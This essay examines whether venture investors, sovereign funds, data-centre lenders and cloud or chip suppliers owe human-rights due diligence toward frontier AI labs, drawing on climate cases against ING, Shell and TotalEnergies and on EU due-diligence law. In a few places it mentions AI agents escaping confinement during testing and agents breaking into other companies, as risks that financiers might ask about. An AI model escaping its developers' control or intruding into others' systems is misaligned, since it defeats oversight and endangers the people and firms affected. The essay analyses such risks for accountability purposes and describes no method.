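In 2021 Amnesty International examined the 50 largest venture firms on a trade journal's list, which had raised $164 billion in five years, and three accelerators, which give start-ups early money and training. The 53 organisations included 41 American, six European and six Chinese ones, according to Amnesty International UK's *World's top ten venture capital firms all failing over human rights*. Amnesty read what each one published about its human-rights checks, wrote to ask for more information, and compared the results with the UNGPs.

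*Risky Business*, a report by Amnesty International, found only one venture capital firm, Atomico, whose human-rights due diligence process potentially met the standard. None of the ten largest firms had such a process. Two of them, Insight Partners and Norwest, made some checks, but the other eight showed no evidence of any. One of those eight, Lightspeed, later invested in Anthropic.

Only six of the 53 firms answered Amnesty's letters, so a firm that checked privately but did not reply would look the same as one that never checked. The study is therefore better evidence of what firms disclose than of what they do. But the UNGPs also expect companies to tell outsiders about their due diligence, so firms that disclose nothing fall short of them even if they checked privately.

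Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre later studied the ten venture funds that had invested the most in generative AI and the two accelerators with the most active investments in it. They reviewed public documents and wrote to each firm's chief lawyer or a senior partner. Amnesty International USA's *Silicon Shadows* reports that three of the 12 firms had publicly committed to considering responsible technology, and one mentioned human rights explicitly. One said it did human-rights due diligence on the companies it backed and on the clients whose money it accepted.

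The newest survey is more encouraging, but its sample is weaker. Reframe Venture, a responsible-investment network, and two partner organisations questioned 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. Fehlinger (2026) reports in *Pioneering VC Survey* that 73% expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially. Yet only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own firm's assessment of AI risks as good, and 27% thought they had enough expertise (ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, by the survey's research lead). Fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence (UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture*, 2026).

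Even these figures probably overstate how many investors check for human-rights harm. The organisers hoped to get 100 replies through their own newsletter (Reframe Venture's *Almost year end wrap up* (2025)), so respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most investors. "Responsible AI" is also a looser idea than human-rights due diligence, and an investor who asked a start-up only about data privacy could claim to cover it. The rise from one firm in 53 to almost half of those surveyed is therefore poor evidence of progress. None of the headline findings concerns catastrophic AI risk. The nearest is that 84% of respondents worried that AI could disempower the people who use it.

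### How much money is involved?

The OECD's AI guidance says venture investment in AI grew from $6.4 billion in 2012 to about $147 billion in 2024. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* gives $8.3 billion for 2012 and $258.7 billion for 2025, or 61% of all venture capital that year. The 2012 figures probably differ because the data provider often adds old deals later.

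Investment reached $257.3 billion in 2021, when Amnesty did its first study. It had halved by 2023 but has since recovered. The OECD's categories are rough. It counts only $35.3 billion for generative AI in 2025, less than the $40 billion round OpenAI alone announced that year, so it may have classified some of the largest labs under another heading.

The median AI deal in 2025 was worth $5 million, but deals above $100 million made up about 73% of the total value, and the five largest came to almost $63 billion. Investors could therefore cover nearly three-quarters of the money by checking only deals above $100 million for human-rights harm, without sending questionnaires to small start-ups.

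### Why few firms check

ILPA's *Engaging Venture Capital GPs on ESG* (2023), a guide from a body that represents investors in venture funds, attributes venture firms' limited attention to environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues to competition for deals, small stakes, limited resources and weak outside pressure. Some of these obstacles matter less for a frontier lab than for an ordinary start-up.

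| Obstacle | How it discourages checks | Does it apply to a frontier lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Short deal timelines | Firms fear that extra questions will cost them a place in the round | Partly; popular labs fill rounds quickly, but an investor putting in billions has reason to take its time |
| Small stakes | A minority investor has little influence over managers | Yes; investors in Anthropic's September 2025 round paid $13 billion for about 7% of the company between them |
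| Founders who choose their investors | A founder with several offers can turn down the firm that asks awkward questions | Yes, for the most sought-after labs |
| Fund life | A fund usually lasts about ten years, so later harm costs its managers little | Less, if serious harm could come within a few years, as some lab leaders warn |
| No public disclosure | Private companies and funds need not publish what they checked | Yes, until the lab files for a listing |

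Clients could change this, because venture firms need their money. But Pandian and Dunbar, who worked on private markets for the PRI, heard that some clients were afraid to raise environmental and social questions in case a successful firm shut them out of its next fund. This was hearsay, though it fits a market where the best firms can choose their clients.

Others do not know what to ask. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports on a survey of American and European clients. Three-quarters saw a significant long-term investment risk in ignoring the harm that data and AI can do to others. Only 19% thought they had the expertise to develop an approach to it, and 88% were interested in ready-made questions for venture firms.

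Pressure on investors may be growing. About half of those in Reframe Venture's survey expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised a fund, and American clients appear to be asking about AI risk directly, without the politically awkward ESG label.

Amnesty blamed venture capital firms' lack of human-rights checks more on unwillingness than inability, according to VICE's *Venture Capitalists Don't Care About Human Rights Abuses, Amnesty Report Shows*. Cost would be a poor excuse, since the ten largest firms had raised more than $82 billion in five years, as Computer Weekly reported. Amnesty's criticism is less fair if the obstacle is competition, because a firm that adds a check on its own may lose the deal to one that doesn't.

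### The investors' case

Venture investors seldom publicly defend the lack of human-rights checks, but they could argue that these checks belong to later investors. A new company may have no product or customers and may change its business within a year. A later investor can examine a working product and put questions to a company that has the staff to answer them. ILPA favours early checks but warns against overwhelming new companies with requests they cannot meet.

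Leaving human-rights checks to later investors is reasonable for most start-ups, but less so for a company founded to build the most powerful AI systems it can, since its main risks are apparent from its plans. The checks also tend not to get done, because later investors can assume that earlier ones did them, and public shareholders, who come last, may find that the founders already control the votes.

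Some investors object to human-rights due diligence in principle. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, described a campaign against technology that goes by names including "tech ethics" and "risk management". His firm has argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models.

A milder version of this argument is that governments should set safety rules, because a law binds every lab, while a cautious fund is just replaced by another investor. That is true of the fund's effect on the lab, but under the UNGPs the fund has its own responsibility whether or not the state does its part. The argument also conflicts with some investors' politics. Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, when he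 ran for Congress.

### The influence of early investors

Early investors often get more influence for less money. Early-stage AI deals averaged $11.8 million in 2025, compared with $131 million for later ones, but the investor that leads an early round can usually negotiate a board seat, regular information and a veto over certain decisions. For example, the venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round in Anthropic in 2023, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board, while Google invested far more and got no seat.

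An early investor worried about catastrophic risk could ask for terms that would be much harder to get later, such as a veto over any weakening of the lab's safety framework. These rights usually end when a company goes public, so the investor would also need the commitments written into the company's governing documents.

Concern about AI catastrophe has entered venture investing mainly through individuals. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He did not need a human-rights framework to raise the subject. Such a framework would not have made other investors share his worry, but it might have obliged them to ask about it. Early investors' influence can also work against safety, because a director from a venture firm has strong reasons to want fast growth.

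### Voluntary tools

Investors who want to check AI companies now have several tools, but hardly any evidence of what they achieve. In November 2023 dozens of venture firms, including General Catalyst, signed voluntary responsible-AI commitments written by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs. They promised to make reasonable efforts to encourage good practice in the companies they backed and to consult the commitments before investing. Nobody enforces these promises, and the signatories do not have to report what they did.

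Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm that backs the model developer Cohere, published its assessment framework for others to adapt. The framework helps investors find the risks in an AI company early and budget for reducing them. The firm hoped others would share redacted cases. Such cases would show whether the framework had ever stopped or changed a deal.

VentureESG, now called Reframe Venture, released a due-diligence toolkit for venture firms in December 2025. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes the toolkit's questions as covering a company's governance, its data, its users' trust and its dependence on particular models and suppliers. These questions are better suited to start-ups that build on another company's model than to frontier labs, which supply such models.

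For clients, the PRI has a standard questionnaire to put to venture firms that are raising money. The firms decide whether to complete it.

OHCHR's B-Tech project, which published advice on investing in technology companies in 2021, is now working with Project Liberty Institute to update human-rights guidance for public and private investors. The work focuses on people's control over their data. In June 2026 the OECD held a session on turning its AI principles into practical guidance for investors, where the Project Liberty Institute (2026) reported that venture firms still lacked shared definitions. Investors could adopt all these tools without asking a lab about loss of control or weapons, unless someone adds questions on those subjects.

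### Sovereign funds

State-owned funds invest alongside venture firms but answer to a government. Under Principle 4 of the UNGPs, states should take additional steps against abuse by companies they own or control, including requiring human-rights due diligence where appropriate. The principle applies to the state, and the fund itself has the same responsibility as any other investor. Qatar's fund, for example, holds a small stake in Anthropic and does not control it. Principle 4 therefore gives Qatar a reason to make its fund check Anthropic for human-rights harm, but does not make Qatar answerable for everything the lab does.

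Sovereign wealth funds' own code, the Santiago Principles of 2008, covers governance and financial transparency but imposes no human-rights duty. Norway's oil fund has much more developed ethical rules, but it generally cannot buy shares in unlisted companies. Other state investors, such as MGX of Abu Dhabi, which invested in OpenAI in 2024, have had the best access to private labs.

A government that invests in AI may also want more than profit, such as data centres in its own country or early access to models, so a lab has reason to do due diligence on its investors too. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that money from the Gulf would probably enrich dictators. He disliked this, but thought it hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

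### Private credit for data centres

Much of the money for AI now goes into buildings and chips, and some of it is private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. None of the surveys above covered these lenders. In October 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, agreed a $27 billion deal with the investment firm Blue Owl for a data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl took 80% of a new company that owns the site, and Meta kept 20%. The new company borrowed most of the money by selling bonds to investors such as Pimco.

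Meta rents the site, so the lenders depend on its rent, but their borrower is a separate company whose business is the building. Like any data-centre lender, they can inspect the site more easily than what the tenant trains there. A bank might at least have signed the Equator Principles, a voluntary code for project lending whose members are mostly banks. The code calls for checks on how a project affects nearby communities, but these also concern the site more than the tenant's models.

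The bonds run for more than 20 years, but Meta's first lease lasts only four, with options to extend, so Meta can reconsider the arrangement long before its lenders can.

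## What does climate change show about due diligence for a harm with many causes?

A lender to a data centre is several steps away from any harm the tenant's models might do, and many other companies are at least as close. Banks that finance fossil fuels are in a similar position. Nobody can trace a flood to one loan, because carbon dioxide from one power station mixes with everyone else's. No NCP or court appears to have applied the UNGPs or the OECD Guidelines to catastrophic AI risk, so climate change, which is also global and long-term, is the nearest test of how those standards work when a harm has many causes.

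### The complaint against ING

In May 2017 Oxfam Novib, Greenpeace, BankTrack and Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, complained to the Dutch NCP about the bank ING (OECD's *ING Bank and NGOs concerning climate policy*). Almost all of a bank's effect on the climate comes through its clients' emissions. The campaigners wanted ING to publish these indirect emissions and set targets for reducing them.

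In its final statement, published in April 2019, the Dutch NCP wrote that the Guidelines require commercial banks such as ING to try to set concrete targets, where appropriate, for bringing their impact into line with international commitments, a passage it repeated in a later evaluation (Dutch NCP, 2020). It considered the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, the most relevant of these commitments. InforMEA's *BankTrack et al vs ING Bank*, an entry in a UN-backed database of environmental law, describes this as an obligation to set climate goals that match the treaty, which is stronger than the NCP's wording. Even so, the Dutch NCP asked more of ING than the Norwegian NCP had asked of the oil fund in the POSCO case, because it wanted a strategy with measurable targets rather than just a strategy.

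ING and the campaigners also reached agreements in mediation. ING would use its own "Terra" approach, which sets goals for each sector it lends to, with two outside methods. PACTA compares clients' production plans with climate scenarios, and PCAF measures emissions. Both sides also agreed to press the Dutch government to ask the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that models energy use, for a scenario that limits warming to 1.5°C. They could not agree on a target without a shared scenario to base it on. The IEA published a net-zero scenario in 2020, though others had also asked for one.

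### Attributing emissions to a bank

PCAF, the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, is an industry body whose formula gives each financier a share of a company's emissions:

financed emissions = (amount lent or invested ÷ value of the company) × the company's emissions

Here, a listed company's value means the market price of its shares plus its debts. Suppose a bank has lent €200 million to an oil company with shares worth €16 billion and debts of €4 billion. The company and its customers emit 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The bank's share is €200 million ÷ €20 billion, or 1%, so the bank attributes 500,000 tonnes to the loan.

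If every lender and shareholder used the formula, their portions would add up to the whole company. A small lender could not say that its portion was too small to count, because the formula gives it a small number, not zero.

The result can mislead, however. If the oil company's share price doubles, its value rises to €36 billion and the bank's share falls to about 0.56%. The bank would then report about 278,000 tonnes, a fall of 44%, although the company sells as much oil as before. The bank can also count the same tonne twice if it lends to both an oil company and an airline that burns its fuel.

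PCAF's formula can't be used to determine a bank's tier either. A bank that makes its loan conditional on cleaner production gets the same number as one that sets no conditions, while OHCHR's test depends largely on that difference in conduct. The number is more useful for deciding which clients to question first and for checking whether a bank has kept its promises.

### What international bodies expect of companies

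When the Dutch NCP handled the ING case, the Guidelines contained little about climate change. The 2023 revision covers it in the environment chapter. Under the commentary, companies should set short-, medium- and long-term targets for their own emissions and, where applicable, those of their suppliers and customers. Under the same chapter, companies should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

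In a June 2023 information note on climate change, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights advised that a company's responsibility to respect human rights includes acting on the actual and potential effects of climate change, and that the three tiers apply. It therefore expects companies to include climate in their human-rights due diligence.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. It held that their duties include regulating private companies. A state may break international law if it fails to protect the climate from emissions, for example by licensing fossil-fuel exploration or subsidising the industry. The court held that responsibility can be established even though there are many emitters, because scientists can estimate each state's share of past and present emissions.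 Anyone claiming damages would still have to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the harm.

### Milieudefensie v Shell

Milieudefensie and other groups sued the oil company Shell in 2019. In 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The order covered Shell's own installations (scope 1), the energy it buys (scope 2) and the rest of its value chain, including customers who burn its fuel (scope 3). Scope 3 makes up around 90% of Shell's emissions, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026).

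Dutch law's unwritten standard of care requires companies to behave as society can reasonably expect. The district judges used human rights and the UNGPs to interpret it. They required Shell to achieve the emissions cut in its own operations but only to make serious efforts to reduce its suppliers' and customers' emissions. Principle 13 of the UNGPs similarly distinguishes a company's own activities from its business relationships.

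The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order against Shell but upheld the company's duty to limit its emissions. The court had no doubt that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right. It held that companies that contribute significantly to climate change and can help combat it must limit their emissions, even where no specific law requires it. The court considered how severe the threat is, how much a company has contributed to it, and how much the company can do about it. It based the duty partly on the UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines, which Shell had endorsed.

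But the court could not determine how much Shell should cut. Climate scientists broadly agree that global emissions should fall by 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, but that figure is an average across all sectors and countries. The judges gave the example of a business that stops burning coal and buys gas from Shell instead. Shell's scope 3 emissions rise, but the world's emissions may fall, so a 45% target would discourage a sale that could help the climate.

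The court then considered a target for oil and gas alone. The experts' figures still ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas after Milieudefensie had recalculated them from a common starting year. The IEA had also changed its forecast. In 2021 it expected oil use to fall by 35% and gas use by 18% by 2030, but two years later it expected falls of 28% and 23%. The judges refused to base a legal obligation for one company on a forecast that keeps changing.

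This reasoning is less convincing for the 25% target, the lowest Milieudefensie requested. Every figure in its recalculation was higher, though Shell disputed the recalculation. The court's point about replacing coal also applies to a 25% target, so the range of estimates was not the only obstacle.

The court also doubted that a cut by Shell would reduce total emissions. Shell resells a great deal of fuel bought from other producers, so it could meet a target by giving up some of this trade, which other companies would take over. For scopes 1 and 2, the judges thought an order unnecessary because Shell had already cut these emissions by 31% between 2016 and 2023 and planned to reach 50% by 2030.

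Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that a duty without a target is too weak. The court heard both sides on 22 May 2026 but has not yet ruled. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a legal guide, predicts that the court's independent adviser will give an opinion by early 2027 and that the judges will rule in the second or third quarter of that year.

The appeal judges also said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty, but they did not have to decide the point. In spring 2026 Milieudefensie began a second case asking for a ban on bringing new fields into production. Manifest's *Shell Faces Renewed Legal Pressure Over Future Oil and Gas Investment* (2026) reports Shell's response that other producers would develop the same resources.

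### The cases against ING, BNP Paribas and TotalEnergies

Six years after the mediation, Milieudefensie sued ING too. It wants the bank to stop financing oil and gas companies that develop new projects and to reduce its emissions in line with the IEA's scenarios. On 9 September 2026 the Amsterdam District Court allowed all the claims to proceed, and hearings should take place in spring 2027 (Milieudefensie (2026)). The group says ING's financed emissions rose by 15% last year. It can make this complaint only because the bank now measures these emissions. As the PCAF example shows, however, the total can change without a change in what the bank's clients emit.

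In *Climate case*, ING argues that dropping clients would make its loan book look greener without making the world greener. The Thun Group defended lending in much the same way in 2017.

The campaign groups Notre Affaire à Tous, Les Amis de la Terre and Oxfam France sued BNP Paribas in Paris in February 2023 under France's vigilance law, which requires large companies to publish and carry out a due-diligence plan. They claim that the bank's plan deals inadequately with the climate risks of its activities. A May 2026 copy of the Climate Litigation Database's entry *Notre Affaire à Tous Les Amis de la Terre, and Oxfam France* lists the case as pending.

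A ruling against another French company could help them. On 25 June 2026 the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026), which is also hearing the BNP Paribas case, gave the oil company TotalEnergies six months to include scope 3 emissions, and measures to deal with them, in its vigilance plan. A judge will review its progress from January 2027. Like Shell, TotalEnergies had argued that it has no influence over its customers' emissions and that an obligation would achieve nothing. The judges rejected both arguments, according to Milieudefensie in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*.

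The Paris and Hague rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts were deciding different questions. Campaigners in The Hague asked the judges to decide how far emissions should fall, and the judges found no reliable figure. The Paris judges only had to decide whether a company could leave its largest source of emissions out of its own risk assessment.

### How catastrophic AI risk differs

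| | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable unit | A tonne of carbon dioxide, with common accounting rules | None; computing power is measurable but is a poor guide to danger |
| Agreed threshold | 1.5°C of warming, with global net-zero emissions around 2050 | Each lab sets its own danger levels |
| Scientific consensus | Broad agreement, which a UN panel with 195 member countries assesses regularly | Wide disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is |
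| History of harm | About 1.2°C of warming and more extreme weather in every region | Limited incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face |
| Number of actors | Billions of users and many producers | A few frontier labs and their suppliers, but many possible misusers |
| Room to correct mistakes | Decades, though some losses are permanent | Possibly very little |

Without a unit for measuring harm, investors cannot set a target of the kind the Dutch NCP wanted. They could use PCAF's formula to work out their share of a lab, which anyone can check, but not the harm to multiply it by. Nobody can say how likely the lab's model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and the result depends heavily on that probability. Suppose a fund owns 1% of a lab whose model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping to kill 100 million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000, and the fund's share is 100. If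 the chance is 1 in 100, the fund's share is 10,000 deaths, and if it is 1 in a million, the share is one.

Labs and cloud providers already measure computing power, but danger does not rise in proportion to it, as warming does with total emissions. Labs keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, and a large model with strong safeguards may be safer than a smaller one without them. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. An investor can use this kind of threshold to choose which models to examine, but not to decide how much risk is acceptable.

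Courts are even less likely to set a fixed limit on AI risk than on Shell's emissions, because experts agree less about AI. The Hague judges had an agreed temperature goal, decades of research and several expert estimates, and still would not choose a percentage by which Shell had to cut its emissions. AI's nearest equivalent to the UN climate panel's reports is the International AI Safety Report, which experts from about 30 countries first published in January 2025. It summarises the evidence on AI risks and notes that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, so a judge could not take a safe level of risk from it.

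Responsibility is easier to establish for AI than for climate change because there are few labs. Climate change results from everyone's combined emissions, so every financier of oil has some part in it, whereas a single model could cause an AI catastrophe. The lab that built the model might then have caused the harm rather than contributed to it, and a fund that had invested only in a different lab might have no connection to the harm. But nobody knows beforehand which lab will be responsible, and investigators might struggle to identify the model afterwards.

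Mistakes are also harder to correct with frontier AI than with climate change. When the IEA revised its forecasts, an oil company could change its plans and catch up. A lab may learn that its confinement is too weak when a model escapes. A lab can reverse some errors by withdrawing a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI could cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it can't recall a model's weights once it has published them.

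### What carries over to AI

Being one cause among many did not excuse Shell or TotalEnergies, and it should not excuse a lab's investors or suppliers either. The Hague court considered the severity of the threat, the company's contribution to it and its ability to help, and all three would be relevant to a large cloud provider. Contribution would be the hardest to show. Shell has sold fossil fuels for more than a century, and scientists can measure the damage they do, whereas a cloud provider would be contributing to a danger that may never materialise.

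In the *Urgenda* case, the Dutch Supreme Court held that states must take preventive measures against an impending danger even if it may not materialise. The ruling concerned the duties of states, and few scientists doubted that climate change was happening. The OECD's rule on scientific uncertainty is addressed to companies but concerns environmental damage, so it wouldn't cover most AI catastrophes. The human-rights chapter of the OECD Guidelines has no equivalent rule, but due diligence on potential harm would make little sense if companies could wait until the harm was certain.

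Campaigners are also more likely to succeed if they ask for a better process than for a particular result. An AI version of the TotalEnergies ruling would require a bank to include the models its clients build in its assessment of human-rights risks, and to say what it was doing about those risks. A judge could decide whether the assessment was missing without deciding how dangerous the models were. But a company can add a page to its plan and change nothing else, which is why the ING campaigners wanted targets. In AI, the best available targets are for actions, such as reporting an escaped agent within a set number of days.

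The argument that someone else will take over the business works differently for AI than for fossil fuels. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company sold the fuel, so moving a sale from Shell to a rival does not reduce the damage. The danger from an AI model depends partly on who builds it and how. If a cloud provider persuades a lab to improve its confinement, that lab's models become safer even if its rivals change nothing. The benefit is smaller if the improvements delay the lab's models and customers move to a more careless lab.

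Anthropic has long argued that it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. Labs can use this argument to defend their own growth, and it resembles the argument that Shell's gas can replace someone else's coal. Engineers can measure that gas emits less than coal for the same energy, but nobody has a comparable way to show that one lab's growth has made the world safer. An investor should therefore be reluctant to accept the claim without evidence about how the lab behaves.

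The Hague judges also discussed carbon lock-in, in which companies that have paid for pipelines and oil fields have a strong incentive to keep using them because running them costs relatively little. A lab that has committed to years of computing payments has a similar incentive to keep training and selling models, even after a warning. The judges thought oil companies should consider this effect before investing in new supply. Before financing a data centre, lenders could likewise ask what a lab would still owe if it had to stop training and selling models.

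Climate litigation is also slow. The final ruling in the first Shell case will probably come eight years after the claim, about three years before the 2030 deadline it is meant to enforce. The ING complaint took almost two years, and campaigners were in dispute with the bank again six years later. In far less time, AI labs went from giving general warnings about autonomous systems to seeing agents break into other companies. Investors and suppliers who want enforceable limits would do better to write them into their contracts now than to wait for a court to find them in the UNGPs.

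## Does any law require this due diligence of banks, investors and suppliers?

The Paris judges in the TotalEnergies case could rely on a French law that makes due diligence compulsory. Germany and Norway have similar laws, and an EU directive will require every member state to have one. None of these laws clearly requires a bank, an investor or a cloud provider to examine a frontier lab that it funds or hosts.

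### The EU directive and its cutbacks

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), adopted in June 2024, requires member states to make large companies carry out human-rights and environmental due diligence. The steps are close to the OECD's, but a supervisory authority in each country can investigate and fine companies. The protected rights include the right to life, so deaths that an AI system might cause could count as a potential adverse impact.

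The directive puts the three tiers into law in slightly different words. It distinguishes harm that a company causes alone, harm that it causes jointly with a subsidiary or business partner, and harm that only a partner causes. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, joint causation includes substantially facilitating or encouraging a partner's harm, which matches the OECD's idea of contribution. But a company's duties towards its partners apply only within its "chain of activities", and the definition excludes most of what financiers and suppliers do for AI labs.

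In February 2026, before any company had to comply, lawmakers cut the CSDDD back. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, made these changes:

| | 2024 text | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Non-EU companies | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion |
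| Civil liability | One regime for the whole EU | Left to each country's law |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| When a partner won't change | End the relationship as a last resort | Suspend it, if the law governing the contract allows |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From July 2029 |

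The new thresholds may cut the number of companies in scope by 70%, according to *Omnibus I*, a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. EU lawmakers argued that the largest companies have the most influence over their partners and the most resources for checking them. They also cited a report on European competitiveness, which called due diligence "a major source of regulatory burden". The higher thresholds probably exclude smaller cloud companies such as Lambda, but large banks and the biggest cloud companies are still well above them.

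Victims will have to rely on national law for compensation. The law firm Linklaters' summary, *EU Omnibus I*, notes that many member states' general liability rules may still cover damage from a breach of due diligence. If a court holds a company liable, that member state must ensure that victims can get full compensation. Victims of the same failure could therefore be compensated in one member state but not in another.

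### Why banks need not examine their borrowers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), the amended text of the CSDDD, counts banks, insurers, pension institutions and fund managers as companies. Those above its thresholds must examine their own operations and their suppliers. The directive excludes investment funds themselves.

The exclusion of customers appears in recital 26, under which financial firms' duties cover "only the upstream but not the downstream part of their chains of activities". The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that no article repeats this. Recitals help courts to interpret a directive but do not create rules by themselves. An argument that the exclusion therefore has no legal force would probably fail, because the articles limit every company's downstream duties to the distribution, transport and storage of its products, and a borrower does none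 of these for its bank.

The directive does not require a bank that lends a lab €2 billion to examine the lab. But if the bank buys the lab's model to answer its customers' questions, the lab becomes a supplier, and the bank may have to consider how the lab developed the model.

The European Commission's original proposal in 2022 would have required banks to check the companies that borrow from them, but only before granting the loan. In December 2023 negotiators agreed to leave the financial sector out, which the trade publication Investment Officer attributed to lobbying. Insurers argued that nobody had worked out a practical way to examine their customers, and asked for the exclusion to be permanent.

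When the European Parliament and the member states adopted the directive, they agreed that rules on financial firms' clients and investee companies were still needed. The Council of the European Union published their joint statement in 2024. The Commission was due to report on the options by July 2026, but Omnibus I deleted that requirement on the ground that the deadline left too little time to learn from the general rules. That concern justified postponing the review rather than abolishing it.

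Clifford Chance may slightly overstate the effect of the change in saying that it removes any possibility of reviewing the exclusion. The Commission must review the whole directive by July 2031, including whether the definition of "chain of activities" needs revision, and the definition could then change for banks as well as for other companies.

BSR, a consultancy, argues in an article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that finance poses its greatest risks to people downstream. This seems right, because a bank's suppliers mostly provide software, offices and cleaning, while its loans pay for mines, dams and data centres. A better defence of the exclusion is that large borrowers will have duties of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI probably earn enough in the EU for the directive to apply to them. But the UNGPs give a company's financiers a separate responsibility because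 the company may do its own due diligence badly.

### Do cloud computing and chips count?

The downstream part of the definition covers business partners that distribute, transport or store a company's *product* for it or on its behalf, whereas the upstream part covers both goods and services. A court would therefore probably conclude that a cloud provider has no downstream duties for its computing services. Even if computing counted as a product, a lab that rents it does not distribute it for the provider.

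A cloud company that resells a lab's models probably has a duty to examine the lab, because the lab then supplies part of what the company sells, and the directive's upstream duties include a supplier's design and development work. A company that only rents servers to a lab seems to have no such duty. The reseller's duty would cover harm from the way the lab develops its models, such as harm caused by agents that escape during testing. It would less clearly cover what other people do with the models after release.

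Chips are plainly products, so a chipmaker would have to check the distributors that sell them on its behalf for abuses such as forced labour in their warehouses. It would not have to check what the final buyers do with the chips. The directive does not cover distribution once authorities have approved the export under the EU's rules on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) or under rules on weapons.

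The Commission's 2022 proposal had also covered the use and disposal of products, but member states removed both, which spares companies from tracking every customer. The exception for controlled exports is reasonable because a government has already considered the risk. But export authorities mainly check whether the goods might go to a dangerous country, an army or a weapons programme. They are much less likely to check whether a civilian lab in a friendly country can control its own models.

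Member states still have some room to close the gap for AI. Omnibus I stops them from adding general requirements to the core steps of due diligence, but it lets them regulate specific products, services or situations, and its recitals give emerging risks as a reason to do so. A country could probably require cloud providers to check any customer that rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. It might not be able to require all banks to check all their borrowers, because the recitals do not allow due-diligence rules for a whole sector.

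### National laws in France, Germany and Norway

| Law | Finance covered? | Customers covered? | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's vigilance law (2017), for companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | Yes | Not named; the law lists subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers as well as the company's own activities | Court orders with penalty payments; damages for harm that a proper plan would have prevented |
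| Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (in force since 2023), for companies with 1,000 employees in Germany | Yes, for their own operations and suppliers | Generally not, including borrowers | Fines of up to 2% of turnover for the largest companies; exclusion from public contracts; no new civil liability |
| Norway's Transparency Act (in force since 2022), for larger companies, some with only about 50 employees | Yes, for their own operations and suppliers | No; "business partners" are companies that supply goods or services | Orders and fines; no new civil liability |

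France's law offers campaigners the best chance of holding a lender to account, because it requires companies to have a plan for risks that result from their own activities, and a court could decide that those activities include lending. Besides the climate case against BNP Paribas, two organisations sued the bank in February 2023 over its services to Marfrig, a Brazilian beef company that they linked to deforestation and forced labour. A ruling that the bank's plan must cover such clients would also matter for loans to AI labs.

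Germany has been weakening its due diligence law. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to abolish the reports companies make under the law and to limit fines to the most serious breaches. The following month, the federal office that enforces the law stopped checking the reports. Even before these changes, the law generally required a German bank to examine its computer suppliers but not the companies it lent to.

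Norway's law is unusual in letting anyone write to a company and ask how it deals with its human-rights risks. The company normally has to answer within three weeks. This right covers only what the due diligence covers, so a Norwegian bank would have to answer questions about a lab whose model it uses, but might refuse questions about a lab it has lent to.

The EU's reporting rules cover more of a bank's business than the EU's due-diligence rules do. Under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover must describe their important effects on people, including those that arise through their value chain, which for a bank includes its lending. A bank could therefore have to report a serious risk from a lab it finances without any duty under the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive to reduce it.

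### AI laws

Laws written for AI place duties mainly on developers and users. Under the EU AI Act, a lab whose model poses a systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The lab is responsible for this security even if someone else owns the servers, so its contract with the cloud provider will have to require the necessary protection.

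The Act also requires companies that supply tools, services or components for a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to agree in writing on the information and technical help they will give its developer. This might apply to some cloud services, but they would be helping the developer comply, not checking on the developer. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets loans will have duties under the Act as a user, but not for lending to a lab.

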